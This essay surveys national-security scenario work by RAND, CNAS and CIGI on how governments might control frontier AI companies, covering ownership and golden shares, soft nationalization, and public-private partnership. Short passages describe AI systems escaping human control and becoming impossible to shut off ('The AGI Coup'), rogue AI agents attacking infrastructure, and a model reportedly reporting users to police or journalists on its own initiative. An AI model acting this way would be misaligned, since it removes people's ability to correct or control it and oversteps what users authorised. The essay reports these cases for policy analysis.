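# How national-security scenarios depict government control of frontier AI companies

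## The scenario sets and how they are made

Frontier AI companies are private firms, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023, think tanks that advise governments on defense and foreign policy have written scenarios about what happens if these firms, or their Chinese rivals, build far more powerful systems. They have also run exercises in which officials and analysts respond to an invented AI emergency. Most of this work concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which analysts at RAND, the American research organization behind much of it, define as AI able to perform any intellectual task that humans can. The usual subject is the balance of power between the United States and China. Because the US government does not own the companies that supply the country's AI, anyone who writes such a scenario takes a position,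 explicitly or by default, on who controls them.

Defense planners had less to guess about with the atomic bomb and the Moon landing because the US government ran those programs, whereas private companies have led the development of AI. In *How Might AI Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations?*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2023) wrote that the government already understood the technology less well than the leading private developers, and they expected it to stay behind. Policymaking is slow, public salaries cannot compete for scarce talent, and nobody had settled whether or how to regulate AI. A planner who wants to know what the United States could do with AI in a future crisis therefore has to guess whether firms outside the chain of command would share what they have, sell it, withhold it, or no longer have a choice.

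A scenario that leaves out the companies still implies something about who controls them. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) in Washington, the main actors are states, and in one stage of the competition one state has AGI and the other does not. That wording makes sense only if a government can use what a company in its territory has built. RAND's crisis exercises have a different default. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) states that anything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is in the current year. Companies that go unmentioned therefore remain private, under the laws and contracts in force on the day of the game.

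### The main works

RAND, a nonprofit that has long worked for the US military, produced most of the published material. The earliest example, a 2023 paper by Pavel and colleagues, also deals most directly with control. It describes four near-term worlds that differ in who controls AI development, including one where American companies lead and another where the US government has sole control. Pavel and colleagues wanted to characterize where AI was heading and identify the factors that matter most for governing it.

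In July 2025 a partly overlapping team published eight scenarios set further in the future, in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations* (Pavel, Ke and colleagues, 2025). The scenarios combine two degrees of centralization, roughly whether one actor or many develop AGI, with four geopolitical results: AGI strengthens the United States, strengthens its adversaries, weakens both, or never arrives because somebody halts its development. The team wanted policymakers to picture such worlds in advance, including unlikely ones.

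RAND's third contribution is "Day After AGI", a series of crisis exercises that has been running since at least April 2025. RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI organizes them to find out what decisionmakers would need to know, own and have planned if an AI crisis broke out.

The August 2026 CNAS study offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI develops. It divides the rivalry into four phases, from both states pursuing AGI to both having it. One of its recommendations is a further scenario exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from reaching AGI.

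The only Canadian work came out of a one-day workshop in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank in Waterloo, Ontario, held it with the Privy Council Office, the department that serves Canada's prime minister and cabinet. About 30 people attended, including security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. Cass-Beggs and da Mota published the results in 2026 in *AI National Security Scenarios* and urged governments to prepare for the whole range of AI futures, including the arrival of AGI or something stronger within five years.

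### Writing a set of scenarios

RAND gives the fullest account of how its scenarios, eight in all, were made. Pavel and colleagues drew on assumption-based planning, a technique RAND described in a 1993 manual. The planner lists the assumptions behind a plan, asks which could fail, and chooses "signposts", observable events that would warn of the failure. The team took as given that AGI is possible and that it will transform the world.

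They first searched Google Scholar for academic literature, using terms such as "geopolitics and AI" and "AI forecasting". They found this literature short on theory, so they added statements from industry, independent journalists and technologists about where AI was going. The source material therefore included the companies' own view of the future before the first interview took place.

The team next drafted scenarios and tested them in 26 interviews. It looked for prominent commentators on geopolitics, technology and AI, preferring people who had written on all three, and the interviewees included former policymakers. The team promised them confidentiality and planned about an hour for each interview. The interviewer presented a handful of early drafts: a renaissance under human control, a complete halt to development, and several failures of governance in which power passed to machines,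 to one country or alliance, or to non-state armed and criminal groups. The interviewer then asked which scenario was most likely, which the interviewee would prefer, and what was missing.

The last two questions in the script are directly about the companies. In one, the private sector leads AI development while the US government largely struggles to understand or influence it. In the other, the government takes over, for instance by nationalizing the computing resources needed to train models, much as it once took charge of nuclear technology. The interviewee had to say what outcome would follow in each case.

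Those two questions cover only the ends of the range. The interview script has no question about a company that stays private but works under government contract, or one whose staff hold security clearances. Several interviewees nonetheless proposed a partnership between states and developers with government oversight, and the study follows them in concluding that neither states nor corporations can govern AGI alone. Their proposal carries some weight because the script did not suggest it, but it is hard to tell how much, since the summary of the interviews groups answers by theme and uses words like "many" and "several" instead of numbers.

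After the interviews, the team revised the drafts into the final eight, choosing the futures with the largest consequences over the most probable ones. Drawing on RAND work on decisions under deep uncertainty, they reasoned that even a small chance of a large enough disaster may call for a response. They also quote the economist Thomas Schelling, who observed in a 1962 foreword to a book about Pearl Harbor that planners tend to mistake the unfamiliar for the improbable and then stop thinking about it.

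The other written sets follow procedures that differ from this one in their details, but they also set probability aside. For the 2023 worlds, Pavel and colleagues asked technologists, policymakers and scholars to criticize their drafts. CNAS assumes a world where AGI is imminent or already here, without judging whether or when it will emerge. It relies on what it calls "informed speculation", based on the history of US-China rivalry and the study of international relations.

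Participants in Ottawa received a background paper in advance, with scenarios that Cass-Beggs and da Mota built from three variables: how fast AI improves, how reliably people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier and how far apart they are. They ask readers to set aside how likely each future is and consider what would follow if it came about. The third variable does not distinguish a private company from a state program, so a single leader could be either, and the question of control over the company has to be introduced separately.

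### Running a crisis exercise

Unlike the written sets, which produce stories, the Day After exercises produce discussion. RAND adapted the format from a gaming method it had developed decades earlier. Smith and colleagues describe a two-hour session for 10 to 16 participants, who don't have to prepare. In the standard version, they play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and runs the meeting. A participant might represent the interests of the Treasury, for example, but wouldn't imitate any real secretary.

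The story is set 12 to 18 months ahead and unfolds in two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the participants on a crisis, and they ask questions and discuss courses of action proposed by their fictional staffs. In the second, the situation changes, usually for the worse, and the participants repeat the process and then review their earlier choices. Some groups also work backwards from the crisis to what might have prevented it.

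In Robot Insurgency, for example, the first turn opens after a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who did it. A week later in game time, participants learn that the attackers are AI agents outside anyone's control. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a scenario centered on a company. Participants first hear that China has launched a $200 billion program to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American firm announces that it has reached AGI and asks Washington for direct support.

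Notetakers record the discussions. RAND analysts then compare the notes from all runs of a scenario and extract the judgments the discussion depended on, the capabilities participants wished the government had, and the "playbooks", or ready-made response plans, that they thought somebody should write. These go into an after-action report.

By October 2025, the series had included 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, according to Rich Girven, one of RAND's researchers on the project. That works out at 13 or 14 people per session. RAND's web page for the series, *"Day After" AGI Games*, has since put the number of simulations in the "hundreds".

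The published record is smaller, with four reports covering 46 runs. Two Moonshots had six runs and Robot Insurgency had four. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) covers ten runs, with 119 participants, of a scenario about a virus designed with AI. The newest and broadest report, *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* (Sytsma and three co-authors, November 2026), draws on 26 runs held between April 2025 and May 2026, with participants from business and civil society as well as government.

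### What the scenarios can and cannot show

An exercise of this kind is decent evidence of what informed people assume and what they ask for under pressure, but its quality as evidence depends on the scenario they are given. The Two Moonshots groups stressed the need for a framework for engagement between the government and the companies building advanced AI, which is unsurprising because a company asks for help in the plot. Robot Insurgency is stronger evidence because no company asks the government for anything. Its central problem is an attack by rogue software, yet many participants remarked that the people able to analyze such software work in the private sector and that the government might need partnerships with AI companies to use their skills.

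Some support comes from outside RAND. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of facilitators who oversaw 43 games of Intelligence Rising, a separate game about AI futures, over four years. It highlights, among other things, the difficulty of aligning corporate with national interests. Agreement among RAND's own publications is weaker evidence because their authors overlap. Gregory Smith is listed as an author on both scenario sets and on all four of the after-action reports above.

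These works do not show how likely any future is. Government takeover is one of four worlds in the 2023 paper, but that does not mean it has a one-in-four chance of happening. A preference that recurs across games is also not a forecast of what a president would do. Girven says the exercises are meant for preparedness, not prediction, and Smith and colleagues leave judgments about the best policies to later analysis of a larger number of runs. Participants discuss options that the designers wrote for the fictional staffs, and with two hours and no preparation, they may not get far beyond them. An option such as a particular legal power over a company could go unmentioned only because the designers did not list it.

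The sharpest recent criticism concerns how scenarios are used outside the exercises. *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi 2026), published by Axios in October 2026, reported that the companies had begun planning their own "day after" scenarios. *The Day After 2* (Lawson 2026) replied that cybersecurity debates had followed the same script for thirty years. In that script, catastrophe is inevitable, the public will panic, only the aftermath will move Washington to act, and the press treats the scenario's existence as evidence for the threat.

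Lawson was writing about the companies and their coverage, but RAND's design has a milder form of one element Lawson described. Smith and colleagues think the United States is unlikely to deal with AGI mainly through policy made in advance, and expect policy to develop through crises. An exercise that begins with a crisis cannot test whether they are right.

Expert assumptions also become outdated. In 2023, Pavel and colleagues wrote that AI lacks obvious inputs for a government to regulate and that computing power was widely available to companies large and small. By 2025, the experts they interviewed named export controls on semiconductors and rules on who may do AI research as ways for policymakers to decide how many actors develop AI at all. The later publication, which came out less than two years after the first, describes the state as having much more leverage.

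## What it means for a government to control an AI company

RAND's interviewers asked experts what would follow if the US government took over AI, giving the nationalization of computing resources as their example. A government that seized every large data center would have a great deal of power over OpenAI or Anthropic, but it wouldn't own either company or automatically have a right to use their models. *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a June 2026 essay in the Cairo Review, similarly argues that the word "nationalization" obscures more precise questions about who holds a model, who may use it and who decides on its release. It helps to distinguish five powers that a government could have over an AI company.

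### Five powers

Ownership is a legal claim on the company, usually a share of its profits and votes at shareholder meetings, though some stakes carry no votes. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, proposes that governments hold small, non-voting stakes in AI companies through a separate wealth fund. Governments would collect returns but have no say in the companies' decisions or in what the models produce.

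Direction of research is the power to decide what the company works on and what it may not work on. A government can have this power over an organization it doesn't own. The US moratorium on gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more dangerous in order to study them, limited what laboratories could do without giving the government a share in the laboratories or a claim to their results.

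Access and use means being able to run a model and choose what to run it for. A government that can run a model may not be free to choose every use. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the US government, including for classified work, but ruled out mass domestic surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon objected to those limits, and the dispute became public in early 2026.

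Release authority is the power to decide whether, when and to whom a model becomes available. The developer normally holds it. Anthropic, for example, withheld its Mythos model from the general public and offered it only to selected technology companies and organizations responsible for critical software. A government could take over this power and leave everything else with the company.

Custody is physical possession of the model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and of the computers that run them. AI companies often rent those computers from cloud providers, so they may not have full custody. A government could own a data center and lease it to a developer on terms that give the government no right to inspect, use or release the developer's models. In practice, custody is the hardest of the five to keep separate from the others. Anyone who copies the weights has the model,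 and the owner of the building can turn off the power, so the lease would be the developer's main protection.

### Intel: ownership with little control

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take a 9.9 percent stake in the chipmaker Intel. According to Intel's *Form 8-K* (2025), a notice to the US securities regulator, the Department of Commerce would pay about $8.9 billion for up to 433.3 million shares. The government had already committed the money to Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes semiconductor manufacturing, so the deal in effect turned a grant into an investment.

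Intel's press release described the government's stake of nearly a tenth of the company as passive, with no board seat and no governance or information rights, although managers usually listen to an owner of that size. Under the agreement, the government must vote for the board's nominees and proposals, and against anything the board doesn't recommend. This strengthens the existing management, and Intel warned investors that it would reduce the influence of other stockholders.

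The department may still vote as it likes on proposals that would breach the agreement or seriously damage Intel's relationship with the government. It also received warrants, which give it the right to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each, but only if Intel stops owning at least 51 percent of its foundry business, the part that manufactures chips. Intel remains free to sell that business, but if its stock were trading above $20, the sale would let the government buy shares below the market price at the other owners' expense. This gives the government some leverage over one strategic decision, through a contract clause that could exist without the government's 9.9 percent stake.

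The written terms of a government's shareholding don't capture its informal influence. Because a government also makes the rules a company must follow, it may not need to vote its shares to influence the company. Intel listed the government's power over laws and regulations among the reasons other firms might hesitate to make deals with Intel.

Similar stakes in AI companies are under discussion. In July 2026, *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was floating the idea that each leading developer give the government a 5 percent stake. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reports that President Trump told *TIME* the government might take stakes in both companies. On terms like Intel's, the government would gain a financial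 interest but little formal say. Kalash worries that a stake could instead give the company influence over the government, because a state that owns part of an AI company may be less willing to investigate it or enforce competition law against it. For the company, giving up a few percent of its equity could be a cheap way to gain political protection.

The Pentagon had put Anthropic under heavy pressure without the government owning a stake in the company. In early July, months after their dispute became public, PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the White House had not discussed one.

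### US Steel: control with almost no ownership

Two months before the Intel deal, the government had acquired nearly the opposite kind of stake in US Steel. Trump let Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company for about $14.9 billion, on conditions that included giving the government a "golden share". According to *Nippon Steel and U. S. Steel Announce Finalized Merger Agreement* (Friedman, McAllister and colleagues, 2025), this special share lets the government appoint and remove one director and veto certain decisions. The government cannot transfer the share, which pays no dividends and carries no other votes.

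The vetoes cover many ordinary business decisions. Techdirt's *Corporate Deal Making Made Easy* reproduces the relevant clause of the company's charter, which has ten items. Without written consent, US Steel may not close, idle or sell its Granite City plant in Illinois before June 2027, or any other production site before June 2035, apart from temporary idling and emergencies. It may not cut employees' base salaries before June 2030. It also needs consent to move its headquarters from Pittsburgh, make a material acquisition of an American competitor, or let its average prices over six months fall below 85 percent of a market index. Anything it does without the required consent is void.

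The charter gives that power of consent to Donald Trump by name, or to his designee, while he is president, and to the Treasury and Commerce departments at any other time. Spotlight PA (2025) reported that the White House said the power goes "to whoever the president is", which doesn't match the charter's wording. In November 2025, Trump delegated the consent powers to an under secretary of commerce and appointed a Commerce Department lawyer to the board (Trump, 2025, *Letter From the President to United States Steel Corporation*).

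The government had used its position by then. In early September, US Steel told the 800 workers at its Granite City plant that operations would stop in November, although it planned to keep paying them, as Fortune (2025) reported. The company then reversed its decision. A 2026 comment in the *Harvard Law Review*, *White House Secures Corporate Governance Interest in the United States Steel Corporation*, treats this as an exercise of the veto. In a statement quoted by Transport Topics, the White House said more precisely that the administration had blocked the plan "with the threat of the president invoking his golden share authority". The threat was enough, so nobody had to establish whether the plan counted as temporary idling, which the charter permits.

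The intervention's long-run effect is harder to tell. In March 2026, U.S. Steel (2026) announced that it had restarted a blast furnace at Granite City and hired about 400 people to support it, but the company attributed the restart to customer demand.

Commentators disagree about what to call this arrangement. Bauerle Danzman (2025), in *Did Trump effectively nationalize US Steel with his 'golden share'?*, concluded that US Steel might not be state-owned but that the government now controlled it. An analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations described the "golden share" label as "optical magic beans" on top of common security conditions and some unprecedented economic ones. These views are compatible because the government's power comes from the list of decisions that need its consent, and a contract could contain the same list without any share.

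The government could demand these terms because US law lets the president block foreign acquisitions that threaten national security. The *Harvard Law Review* comment describes the golden share as legally solid, partly because courts cannot review the president's finding that a threat exists. The president doesn't have this power over a frontier AI company with American owners and no foreign buyer. To get a golden share in OpenAI, the government would need either a new law or a bargain over something else OpenAI wanted.

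Neither Intel nor US Steel builds frontier models, so these cases can only show that the powers are legally separable. A steel plant stays where it is during a dispute between its owner and the government, but an AI company's researchers can resign, and its model weights fit on portable storage.

### A private company that needs permission

A hypothetical frontier AI company has no state shareholder and no government contract. Its owners keep all the profits, choose the research and store the weights on their own machines. The only law that applies to it bars it from releasing anything without one official's written consent.

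Drug makers similarly cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration approves it, yet Pfizer is not considered a state company. But the agency explains what evidence it wants, and a company can challenge a refusal in court. Suppose the official who approves AI models need not give reasons and faces no deadline or appeal. A company that cannot earn anything from a new model until this person agrees will soon ask what would help secure approval. The answer might be an early look at the model, or a research team for the Pentagon. The official could obtain access and some direction of research by bargaining, though the law grants neither.

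The official can refuse a release but cannot order the company to build anything. The company can also keep using an unreleased model internally. If the model's main value is in speeding up the company's own AI research, controlling its release comes too late.

A real dispute in 2026 came close to this case. The government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's Mythos 5, because it believed it had learned of a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic said the problem was limited and didn't justify broad restrictions. According to The Cairo Review, Amazon's cloud division had reportedly alerted officials, and the companies, intelligence agencies and White House seem to have improvised the decision. No settled procedure gave anyone the role of our imaginary official. The government still influenced the release, which suggests that planners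 shouldn't infer who has release authority from statutes alone.

### The soft nationalization argument

Many people who expected the US government to take control of AI pictured a single state program like the Manhattan Project. In 2024 a group of AI governance researchers argued that control would arrive more gradually. They called the process soft nationalization: a build-up of government control over companies that stay privately owned. Their argument runs as follows:

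1. Private American companies lead in AI and will be among the first to develop systems with transformative capabilities.
2. Those systems will have large effects on national security and the balance of power.
3. The US government places a high priority on military and technological superiority, especially over China.
4. It will therefore take increasing control of the companies as its security concerns grow.

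The researchers expected this to happen through "levers", policy measures that the government can combine to suit the situation. They listed thirteen groups of levers, each ordered from mild to intrusive. The shareholding group, for example, starts with a minority stake, followed by a golden share, a majority stake and a full purchase. By that ranking, the government's stake in US Steel is more intrusive than its stake in Intel, even though its financial interest in Intel is much larger.

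Three invented scenarios show different forms of government control. In one, China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of leading researchers, and the US government restricts where such researchers may work and travel. In another, Chinese progress on autonomous weapons leads the government to require security clearances and permits for advanced chips, and to put its representatives on AI companies' boards. The government buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, after a biotech startup's AI makes it easy to design extremely lethal viruses.

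Full takeover comes last for several reasons. American policymakers tend to credit private competition for the country's lead and would worry about losing it. Some developers belong to corporations worth more than a trillion dollars, so seizing them would be a huge legal and financial undertaking. The researchers also thought milder measures would usually give the government what it needed.

The premise about American leadership has held up so far, but government control could weaken it. The Cairo Review argues that if Washington can restrict American models through opaque security decisions, foreign customers have more reason to choose Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The premise about security looks stronger than it did in 2024. By June 2026, the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks, and Anthropic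 had judged the model too dangerous for general release.

The desire for superiority is a weaker basis for the argument. A government that wants to stay ahead might take control of its leading companies or leave them alone because they are winning. The argument uses the same desire to explain why Washington will increase its control and why it will stop short of a takeover. A definite prediction would require specifying when fear for security outweighs faith in competition. Governments also have other reasons to intervene. The administration justified the golden share on national-security grounds, but the share's first known use was to protect a plant with 800 workers.

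US government control over AI companies has probably increased overall since 2024, with at least one large reversal. In 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial resources for defense, to make developers report safety-test results. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. A June 2026 order asks companies for early access to their models, but participation is voluntary and the order rejects a licensing system. The Fable 5 restriction and the talk of equity stakes point towards more control.

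One of the two main objections readers raised when the argument appeared was that it treats AI like a normal technology. They argued that a government convinced that superintelligence would decide the future of civilization would find a way past the legal and economic obstacles and nationalize AI, or do something indistinguishable from it. The researchers answered that owning AI differs from controlling it, and that the government probably wants only certain kinds of control. They also expected officials to take several years to become that alarmed, and to try many of the levers in the meantime. This answer works if AI improves gradually enough to give officials those years.

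The other objection was to the term itself. Most American industries are heavily regulated, but they aren't called nationalized, or even softly nationalized. Government contracts and routine monitoring are weak evidence of any kind of nationalization, and people who would accept monitoring might oppose it if it were called nationalization. The researchers conceded that the label fits some of their levers poorly. The theory is hard to test if every contract counts as a step towards nationalization, because almost anything the government does will then confirm it.

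### Escalation in stages

The Cairo Review also predicts that control will grow while the companies stay private, but it divides the process into stages. The government first seeks visibility through mandatory reporting, model evaluations and disclosure of large computing clusters. The second stage is conditional permission, in which officials gain a say over risky deployments and restrict who may use a model or obtain its weights. The third is operational integration, with classified development, secure facilities and government priority over computing capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail or a crisis occurs.

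Four kinds of event could push Washington towards integration or beyond:

- A model crosses a widely recognized threshold of danger, for example in hacking or biological engineering.
- Regulators learn too late about a major training run or deployment, or cannot evaluate it independently.
- The military comes to depend on frontier models and demands guaranteed access and the power to override the supplier.
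- A geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough, threatens the American advantage.

These triggers make the account more specific than the soft nationalization argument, which relies on a general rise in concern. The essay also gives cloud providers, AI executives and China larger roles than the 2024 argument does. Because they host the models, cloud providers can influence a release, as Amazon reportedly did with Fable 5. AI executives strengthen the case for state authority when they compare their products to nuclear weapons. Beijing already steers its companies through procurement, computing resources and administrative guidance, so it has less need to seize them. Washington and Beijing may each read the other's measures as preparation for conflict and tighten their own control in response.

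The order of the stages already looks doubtful. In June 2026 model evaluations were still largely voluntary, so the government hadn't completed the visibility stage. Yet it had already restricted a deployment, which belongs to the conditional permission stage, and Anthropic engineers were reportedly working inside the National Security Agency, which looks like operational integration. These events fit the 2024 picture of levers that officials combine as needed better than they fit a fixed sequence. The Fable 5 dispute does fit the essay's prediction that authority will grow through improvised responses to crises.

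The triggers can also be tested. The Cairo Review regards Mythos as an early version of the first trigger. Washington responded with a voluntary scheme and a temporary restriction, a small step in the predicted direction. If a model clearly crossed the threshold, or the military came to depend on one, and the government still sought no further powers, that would be strong evidence against the staged account.

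The soft nationalization argument would fail if government control did not increase for years while models became more dangerous and officials more worried. For that test to be fair, defenders of the argument could count as an increase only cases where one of the five powers passes to the state and the company cannot take it back. An abrupt takeover of a leading developer, with few milder measures tried first, would also count against the argument. That takeover could still be consistent with the staged account if it followed a catastrophic cyberattack, because in that account a crisis can cut the process short. A seizure in calm conditions, while milder measures were working, would refute both the argument and the staged account.

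## Voluntary partnership between government and AI companies

A partnership between a government and an AI company is voluntary if the company can legally decline or leave it. The company keeps its owners, its research agenda and its model weights, and the government gets what the company agrees to give. Several of the experts RAND interviewed for its 2025 scenarios thought some form of partnership would produce the best outcome. However, the scenarios give little detail about how a partnership would work, and in the scenario RAND cites as an example of close partnership, a government takes direct control.

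### RAND's eight scenarios

Each scenario has a short vignette and a discussion of the assumptions behind it. The table compares the vignettes on the five powers a government might hold over an AI company: ownership, direction of research, access and use, release authority, and custody. Pavel and colleagues did not write the vignettes around these powers, and many don't mention most of them.

| Scenario | Who develops AGI | Powers the state holds | Who gains |
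|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | Companies and research labs in the United States, Europe, China and Japan | Some release authority, because the United States and its allies keep AGI from adversaries; use by defense organizations. Silent on the rest | The United States and its allies |
| 2. Cold War 2 | The United States and China, described only as nations | Military use; each government tries to keep research from the other. Silent on powers over companies | Neither clearly, but the United States loses its edge |
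| 3. The Wild Frontier | Many states, companies and other groups | Military use; states cannot control who obtains models. Silent on the rest | Non-state actors, at the expense of states |
| 4. The Corked Bottle | The United States and China, which keep funding AGI despite a treaty restricting it | Treaty limits on research, with monitoring of data centers; cautious use. Silent on powers over companies | Nobody clearly; the standoff is unstable |
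| 5. The New '90s | US companies, in partnership with the government | Direction of research and release authority; military use implied. Silent on state ownership and custody | The United States |
| 6. Authoritarian Advantage | Not stated; China leads in putting AGI to use | Use for surveillance and repression. Silent on powers over companies | China |
| 7. The AGI Coup | A few well-resourced companies | Military use. Silent on the rest | The AGI systems, which escape human control |
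| 8. Mushroom Cloud Computing | Nobody yet; the United States is ahead | Silent on all five; the United States denies China advanced chips | Nobody; the danger of war grows |

No state owns an AI company in any of the eight vignettes. Governments use AGI in nearly all of them, with no explanation of how they get it. An army could buy a model on the company's terms, order the company to supply it, or build its own, and only the first is a voluntary partnership. Cold War 2 treats the two countries as the developers, so the question doesn't arise there, although the discussion after it mentions large firms as well as states.

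In The Corked Bottle, both powers sign a treaty restricting AGI but secretly continue to fund it. This would require developers who are willing to take part and keep quiet, and the vignette doesn't identify them. An American company with employees who can resign and customers abroad might not volunteer.

These gaps arise because the team built the scenarios around the number of developers. The team treated the relationship between industry and government as a secondary variable and included it where it seemed particularly important. This relationship plays the largest part in The New '90s.

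### Partnership and direct control in "The New '90s"

The vignette begins with American companies creating AGI in an "unprecedentedly close partnership" with their government. AI turns out to favor attackers, partly because it is much better at finding security flaws in software than at fixing them. In response, the government decides to "directly control AI development" and not to let the technology spread widely. Foreign rivals end up more than a year behind in creating AGI and several years behind in applying it. The United States then decides who gets access to the most advanced systems and how to distribute their benefits.

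Whether this is still a partnership depends on what would happen to a company that refused, and no company in the vignette refuses. The firms may have accepted government direction in exchange for chips, protection from spies and a share of the profits. A firm that could end such a deal would still be a partner, just as a shipbuilder is when it builds to the navy's specifications.

The text better supports a less voluntary reading. The government alone makes the decision, out of fear that widespread use of AI would destabilize existing institutions. A government with that fear would have little reason to let a leading developer leave the partnership and release its model independently. If the companies can't leave, the arrangement is soft nationalization, in which firms remain private but the state directs them.

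However, the new data centers serve "small and large companies alike", which use them to develop and deploy AGI. Direct government control over every project would be hard to reconcile with that many developers. The government may instead control the computing power and let companies compete for it. The companies would then keep some freedom over their research but would need the state's permission to do it at scale.

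In the conclusion of their RAND paper, Pavel and colleagues cite The New '90s as an example of close public-private partnership and observe that such scenarios turn out differently from those with minimal coordination. A policymaker who read only the conclusion could credit partnership with a result that, in the vignette, comes partly from direct government control. Either way, the result isn't a finding, because the team chose "AGI strengthens the United States" as one of its four outcomes and then wrote a story that leads there.

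### Looser development, and companies that lose control

The United States also gains an advantage in scenario 1, with much less government control. Companies in several countries develop AGI, and American firms, universities and defense organizations adopt it quickly. The U.S. government and its allies restrict adversaries' access to chips, data and AGI, and agree on common rules that let companies deploy AGI in American and European markets. Widespread use makes society safer because ordinary organizations gain cheap tools for resisting cyberattacks.

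The two scenarios differ most in whether they assume that defensive uses of AGI keep pace with offensive ones. Defense keeps pace in scenario 1, so the government can tolerate AGI's spread, but it falls behind in The New '90s. If RAND's reasoning is right, how much control a government wants will depend on this balance, which it may learn only after powerful models exist. A partnership agreed while defense was keeping up could come under strain as soon as a new model favored attackers.

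Scenario 1 also depends on AGI being profitable. American companies develop AI for commercial reasons, and Pavel and colleagues note that if AI isn't profitable, the government might have to invest much more aggressively to keep development going. A voluntary partnership could therefore end because the company can no longer afford to take part, even without a dispute over security.

The AGI Coup at first seems to argue against leaving AGI development to companies. In its scenario, a few rich firms race to build AGI, use AI to speed up their own research and skimp on safeguards. The AI systems begin to coordinate to pursue goals of their own, and people come to rely on them so heavily that nobody can turn them off.

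But militaries adopt the technology just as hastily in this scenario, and states race alongside the companies. Discussing the scenario, Pavel and colleagues apply the loss of control to any developer of AGI, whether a state or a company. A government project hurrying to beat China could make the same mistakes. A check by somebody with the authority to slow things down and no stake in winning might have helped. A government could provide that check as a company's partner, but less easily if it were also the customer pressing for early delivery.

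### What RAND's interviewees wanted

Several interviewees proposed a partnership that would combine private innovation with government oversight and international cooperation. Many interviewees were uneasy about AGI being developed mainly by the private sector. Some worried about concentrated power, whether companies or states held it, and others doubted that governments could keep up with the technology.

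Interviewees disagreed about who should belong to a partnership. A broad one would need rules that involved many parties, possibly including America's rivals. Some interviewees thought a smaller one, limited to the United States and its allies, was more likely to benefit the United States. They were similarly split over a "CERN for AI", a single international body for AGI development modeled on the European physics laboratory. Some favored it, while skeptics wanted the United States to try to keep a permanent lead with a group of trusted partners.

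This disagreement was about countries, and the published summary of the interviews doesn't cover what a company would have to share, what it could refuse or who would decide on a release. RAND concludes that experts "consistently emphasized" the need for states and corporations to cooperate, but the appendix attributes the partnership proposal to "several". More experts appear to have agreed that the two sides need each other than agreed on any particular arrangement.

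### The case for partnership

In November 2025, CNAS published a fuller argument, *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers. It describes the risks of AI as a public problem arising from privately held technology. The companies have the models and the people who understand them, while the government has the duty to protect the country and much of the knowledge about what threatens it.

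AI companies have far more resources than the government. Egan and colleagues report that private owners hold almost 94 percent of computing power in the United States. Four companies, Meta, Amazon, Google and Microsoft, expected to invest as much as $320 billion in AI in 2025. The government's main body for testing AI models, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department, received between $10 million and $20 million that year. The highest salary in its parent agency's AI evaluation budget was $164,000, while a comparable post at OpenAI paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus equity.

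Companies, in turn, can't judge every danger by themselves. A tester can't tell whether a model would help somebody build a nuclear weapon without knowing which details are secret and which are hard to work out. Anthropic has worked on this since early 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear stockpile. Early access to models also gives the government time to prepare. Cheaper and foreign models can usually match a frontier model's capabilities soon afterwards, and Egan and colleagues want officials to use the interval to strengthen defenses, such as those against biological attack.

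Companies gain from the exchange too. OpenAI and Anthropic reported that CAISI and its British counterpart had helped them find weaknesses in their defenses against jailbreaks, which are techniques for bypassing a model's safeguards. AI companies also share an interest in avoiding a disaster. After the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, the United States approved no new reactors for more than 30 years, even though nobody died at Three Mile Island.

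A shared interest doesn't make every company behave well, however, because a careless one benefits from the others' caution. Egan and colleagues give several reasons to expect voluntary openness to decline. Anthropic drew criticism for disclosing that its Claude Opus 4 model, when encouraged to take initiative, would often try to report users' serious wrongdoing to the police or journalists. Later tests found similar behavior in other companies' models, so Anthropic had looked worse because it disclosed more. Lawyers reportedly advised one developer against working with the government on tests for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers, because the results might expose it to liability or regulation. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google promised to report its systems' capabilities, but it took three weeks after launching Gemini 2.5 Pro to publish a brief account and longer to publish a full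 one.

The CNAS argument supports cooperation more strongly than it supports keeping that cooperation voluntary. Egan and colleagues accept voluntary agreements for now, partly because they think heavy regulation based on speculative risks could hold back American firms while leaving Chinese firms unrestricted. But they want the White House to prepare a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing in case the agreements fail. Under the testing rules they envision, a developer could not deploy a model with dangerous capabilities until it had shown that the safeguards were adequate, which would give the government considerable authority over releases.

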